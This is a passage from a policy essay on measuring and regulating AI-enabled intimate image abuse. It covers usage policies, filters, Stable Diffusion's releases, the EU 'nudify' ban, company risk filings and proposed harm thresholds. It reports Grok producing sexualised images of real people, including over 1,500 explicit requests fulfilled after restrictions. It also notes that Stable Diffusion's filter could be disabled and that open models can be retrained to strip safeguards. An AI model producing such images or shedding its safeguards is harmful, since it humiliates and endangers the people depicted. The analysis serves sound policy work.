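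This affects how to read the survey's main result, that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments took no extra precautions. Experts who gave the same 10% estimate could have had very different outcomes in mind. One thinking of deaths would have to imagine a disaster that killed a million people, while one thinking of money could imagine something much more ordinary. Losses reported to the FBI were $20.9 billion in 2025, only a small part of which involved AI, and five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion.

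The survey's scale has ten areas of harm and also draws on CSET's framework, so it probably had no separate area for psychological harm. Experts who wanted to count mass distress would have had to put it under an area such as human rights or social harm. The survey is therefore weak evidence that experts consider psychological harm less important than its top-ranked harms.

### Policies, filters and training data

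Developers mostly handle non-financial harm with rules and technical controls that have no numerical threshold. Their usage policies ban sexual images of children and sexual images of real people without consent. They use filters to block requests or check finished images, and they suspend users who break the rules. In April 2024, companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI signed child-safety principles that commit them to keeping abuse material out of their training data.

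Anthropic published a broader approach to harm in 2025. It covers physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, as well as harm to individual autonomy. Staff consider factors such as how likely a harm is, how many people it would affect and how long it would last. These are close to the inputs of the Home Office formula for distress, but Anthropic uses them to guide judgement without calculating a total. The approach can influence usage policies and product design, but it does not set a level of distress at which the company would have to delay a model.

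A ban in a usage policy can be stricter than any threshold, since no number of sexual images of children is acceptable. But someone still has to decide how well a filter must work before release. Suppose users make 1 million attempts a month to undress real people in photos. A filter that blocks 97% of attempts would let through 30,000 images. One that blocks 99% would let through 10,000, but might also block more doctors, artists and people editing their own holiday photos.

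If a company reports only that it "prohibits" such images, outsiders can't distinguish between these outcomes. Assessors would need both the share of abusive requests that succeed in testing and the number that succeed after release, because attackers change their wording once they learn what a filter blocks.

Developers can intervene earlier by removing sexual images from the training data, because a model that has never seen them is worse at making them. But large-scale removal depends on accurate detection, which can be hard. Amazon's scan of its training data had a 99.6% rate of false positives. Removal is also less useful if anyone can retrain the model.

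### An open-weight image model

Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download, illustrates this problem. Its developer, Stability AI, released the first version in 2022 with a safety filter that users could disable by editing a few lines of code. For version 2, released later that year, the company filtered sexual images out of the training data. Some users complained that the new version drew people badly, and the company loosened the training data filter in version 2.1. People who had downloaded the first version could keep using it.

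A safer new version of an open model may therefore do little to reduce harm if the old version is good enough for abuse. The first release was the decision that mattered most. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes the same point about advanced language models, which users can retrain at little cost to remove their safeguards. It adds that licences forbidding misuse are hard to enforce.

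One proposal is tiered release, in which a developer gives wider access to a model only as evidence of its safety accumulates. No common standard exists for when to publish a model's weights, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own framework.

In a tiered release, the developer of an image model could first offer it as an online service and measure how often users try to make sexual images of real people and how often they succeed. The developer would publish the weights only if the model remained bad at making these images after deliberate attempts to retrain it to do so. This would delay legitimate uses, and a determined group could still retrain the model later with more data. The argument for waiting is that the developer cannot recall weights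 after publishing them, whereas it can fix an online service the next day.

### The EU ban on "nudify" tools

A ban removes the need to estimate harm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act that took effect on 2 December 2026. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), it covers AI systems that make realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

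A company that supplies an AI system breaks the rule in either of two situations. One is that the system is meant for making such material, like an app sold for undressing people in photos. The other applies to general tools and has several conditions:

- the result is reasonably foreseeable
- users can reproduce it without significant technical changes
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people report

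The ban therefore works as a condition of release. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards that could let a provider stay on the market. Companies that use someone else's system are liable only if they use it for the purpose of making the banned material.

The ban applies even if the victim never proves distress or never learns of the image, cases that surveys and disability weights cannot handle. However, it treats a tool used against ten people the same as one used against a million, except perhaps when a regulator sets the fine.

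Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. The lower figure applies to small businesses, so a nudify app with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000, however many people its users had abused.

This is a serious weakness if most of the abuse comes from small operators. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeted and Ignored* that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based outside the EU. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found deepfake pornography linked to 50 of the members, including 46 women.

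Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that displayed their biography or portrait beside a link to an AI tool for making such images. Many of the other search results were records of pages that had disappeared or may never have held an image. The study is therefore better evidence of how easily someone could target these politicians than of how many images exist. A page that invites strangers to make a sexual image of a named woman may distress her even if nobody follows the link.

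Shultz and colleagues want the ban to extend to these linking pages and to the misuse of open-weight models. Open models are a hard case because the ban's reach depends on whether users need to make significant technical changes. If someone has to retrain a downloaded model before it will produce nudes, the original developer may not be liable. The person who retrains it and offers it to others could be liable, but may be anonymous.

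Shultz and colleagues also criticise the EU for relying on victims to find and report images, and for setting no fixed deadline for removing them. The US and UK now require removal within 48 hours. A deadline limits an image's spread only after someone finds it, so Shultz and colleagues would judge policies by how much abuse they prevent rather than by how many images platforms remove.

### How the rules apply to Grok

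X restricted what Grok would produce after the surge of sexualised images in January 2026, but the restrictions were incomplete. Fontana and colleagues found that Grok fulfilled more than 1,500 explicit requests in February and March. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, and the European Commission each opened a formal investigation into X in January, under laws on harmful online content that set no minimum number of casualties or amount of financial loss.

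The episode would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even with hundreds of thousands of victims, because people requested the images, the offences were sexual, and property losses were probably small. However, a company that had signed the EU code might have to report serious harm to a single victim's mental health.

The EU ban came 11 months too late to cover the surge, but it shows what regulators would now ask. The abuse was foreseeable, because earlier tools had already led to it, and easy to reproduce, because one public message was enough. The main dispute would be whether Grok's safeguards were adequate and how quickly X corrected them.

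The ban might also miss much of the abuse because it covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, while many Grok images showed women in bikinis or other minimal clothing. Depending on how regulators interpret those terms, a request to put a colleague in a bikini could be legal under this rule, even if she found the result as humiliating as a nude. A measure of harm based on victims' reports would include such cases.

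### What companies tell investors

Thresholds and bans are useful only if someone knows what harm occurred. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission record harm from AI. Companies with shares registered in the US must describe their material risks in these filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so harm to other people counts only if it could cost the company money.

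The researchers collected AI incidents from three public databases and matched 1,901 of them to filings the companies involved made before and after. They checked whether the filings mentioned the same type of risk. In half of the incidents, the company did not mention that risk either before or after the incident.

| Kind of incident | Share whose risk type the company never disclosed |
|---|---|
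| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 42% |
| All incidents | 50% |
| Social system harms, such as disinformation | 98% |

Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, but disclosure is improving. The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

Companies left fraud out of these filings more often than system failures, even though fraud victims lose money. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is because the victims bear the loss, since a platform rarely loses money when a deepfake advertisement cheats a pensioner. Putting a dollar value on victims' distress would therefore not be enough to make companies include it. The companies would have to expect to pay, for example through fines, which can reach 10% of worldwide revenue under UK online safety law.

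The study is a limited guide to non-financial harm. It does not give separate results for psychological harm or intimate image abuse, and it leaves out companies that were not registered in the US, including OpenAI and X. Matching by type of risk is also generous, because a vague sentence about harmful content can count as disclosure. A company that omits a risk from its filings may still be working to reduce it.

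### Whether personal harm needs its own threshold

One response to these gaps would be to widen the existing thresholds so that a risk could count as catastrophic because of psychological harm. But the chairs who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter want regulators to enforce its obligations only for risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them.

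This position makes sense for the problem it was meant to address. An advanced model might help someone build a biological weapon when older models could not, so testing it before release could prevent an irreversible disaster. Testing whether the same model can make fake nudes would do less good if offenders could turn to hundreds of other tools. The companies behind most nudify apps would not be covered anyway, because they do not train the most advanced models.

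Widening the threshold could also make it meaningless. With hundreds of millions of users, a popular chatbot will almost certainly contribute to serious distress in more than 50 people. If that counted as a catastrophe, every major model would exceed the threshold on the day of its release. Companies would then either stop releasing models or, more likely, treat the threshold as a formality, even when assessing weapons risks.

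Civil-society groups argued the opposite while the code was still a draft. In a joint letter published by the US digital rights organisation CDT (2025), they objected to treating risks to fundamental rights as optional. They pointed out that the *International AI Safety Report* already described scams and non-consensual intimate images as well-established harms. A rule that concentrates on possible future disasters can neglect these everyday harms.

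The total harm from that abuse could be as large as the harm existing thresholds are meant to cover. The earlier comparison of fraud and image abuse used a loss of 0.06 healthy years per case of image abuse. At the US value of about $179,000 per healthy year, 93,000 cases would match SB 53's $1 billion threshold. If the distress lasted two months, as the Home Office assumes for fraud, the number would be nearly 400,000. UNICEF's estimate of 1.2 million child victims a year in 11 countries is well above both figures, though no single model caused all those cases.

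A separate threshold for widespread personal harm would address both sides' concerns better than a wider definition of catastrophe. It would count the identifiable people harmed across separate offences in a year, rather than the dollars lost in a single incident. Crossing it could also have milder consequences. For example, if there were evidence that offenders had used a model against 1,000 people in a year (an invented number), the developer could have to investigate, report publicly and fix the safeguards by a deadline, without halting the model.

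A limit on the total number of victims would, on its own, be unfair to large services. A service with 500 million users could exceed a limit of 1,000 victims despite excellent safeguards, while an app with 2,000 users, most of them abusers, might stay below it. The app would fail a limit on the share of abusive requests that succeed, but the larger service could meet that limit and still have a very large number of victims. Regulators could require companies to meet both limits.

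The count would also depend on how hard a company looks for cases, just as recorded crime depends on policing, so the threshold could penalize companies that look harder. Independent researchers could reduce this problem by testing every service with the same requests and sampling public outputs, as several groups did with Grok. That would not work for images that users keep private or for open models that users run on their own computers.

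Developers cannot count victims before release, so the threshold would have to rely on tests. Testers could make a fixed set of attempts to use the model to create fake nude images of, impersonate or blackmail people who had agreed to take part, and the developer could delay the release if too many attempts succeeded. The developer would still have to judge how much harm to tolerate when setting the acceptable success rate, but outsiders could see that rate and compare it with what happened after release.
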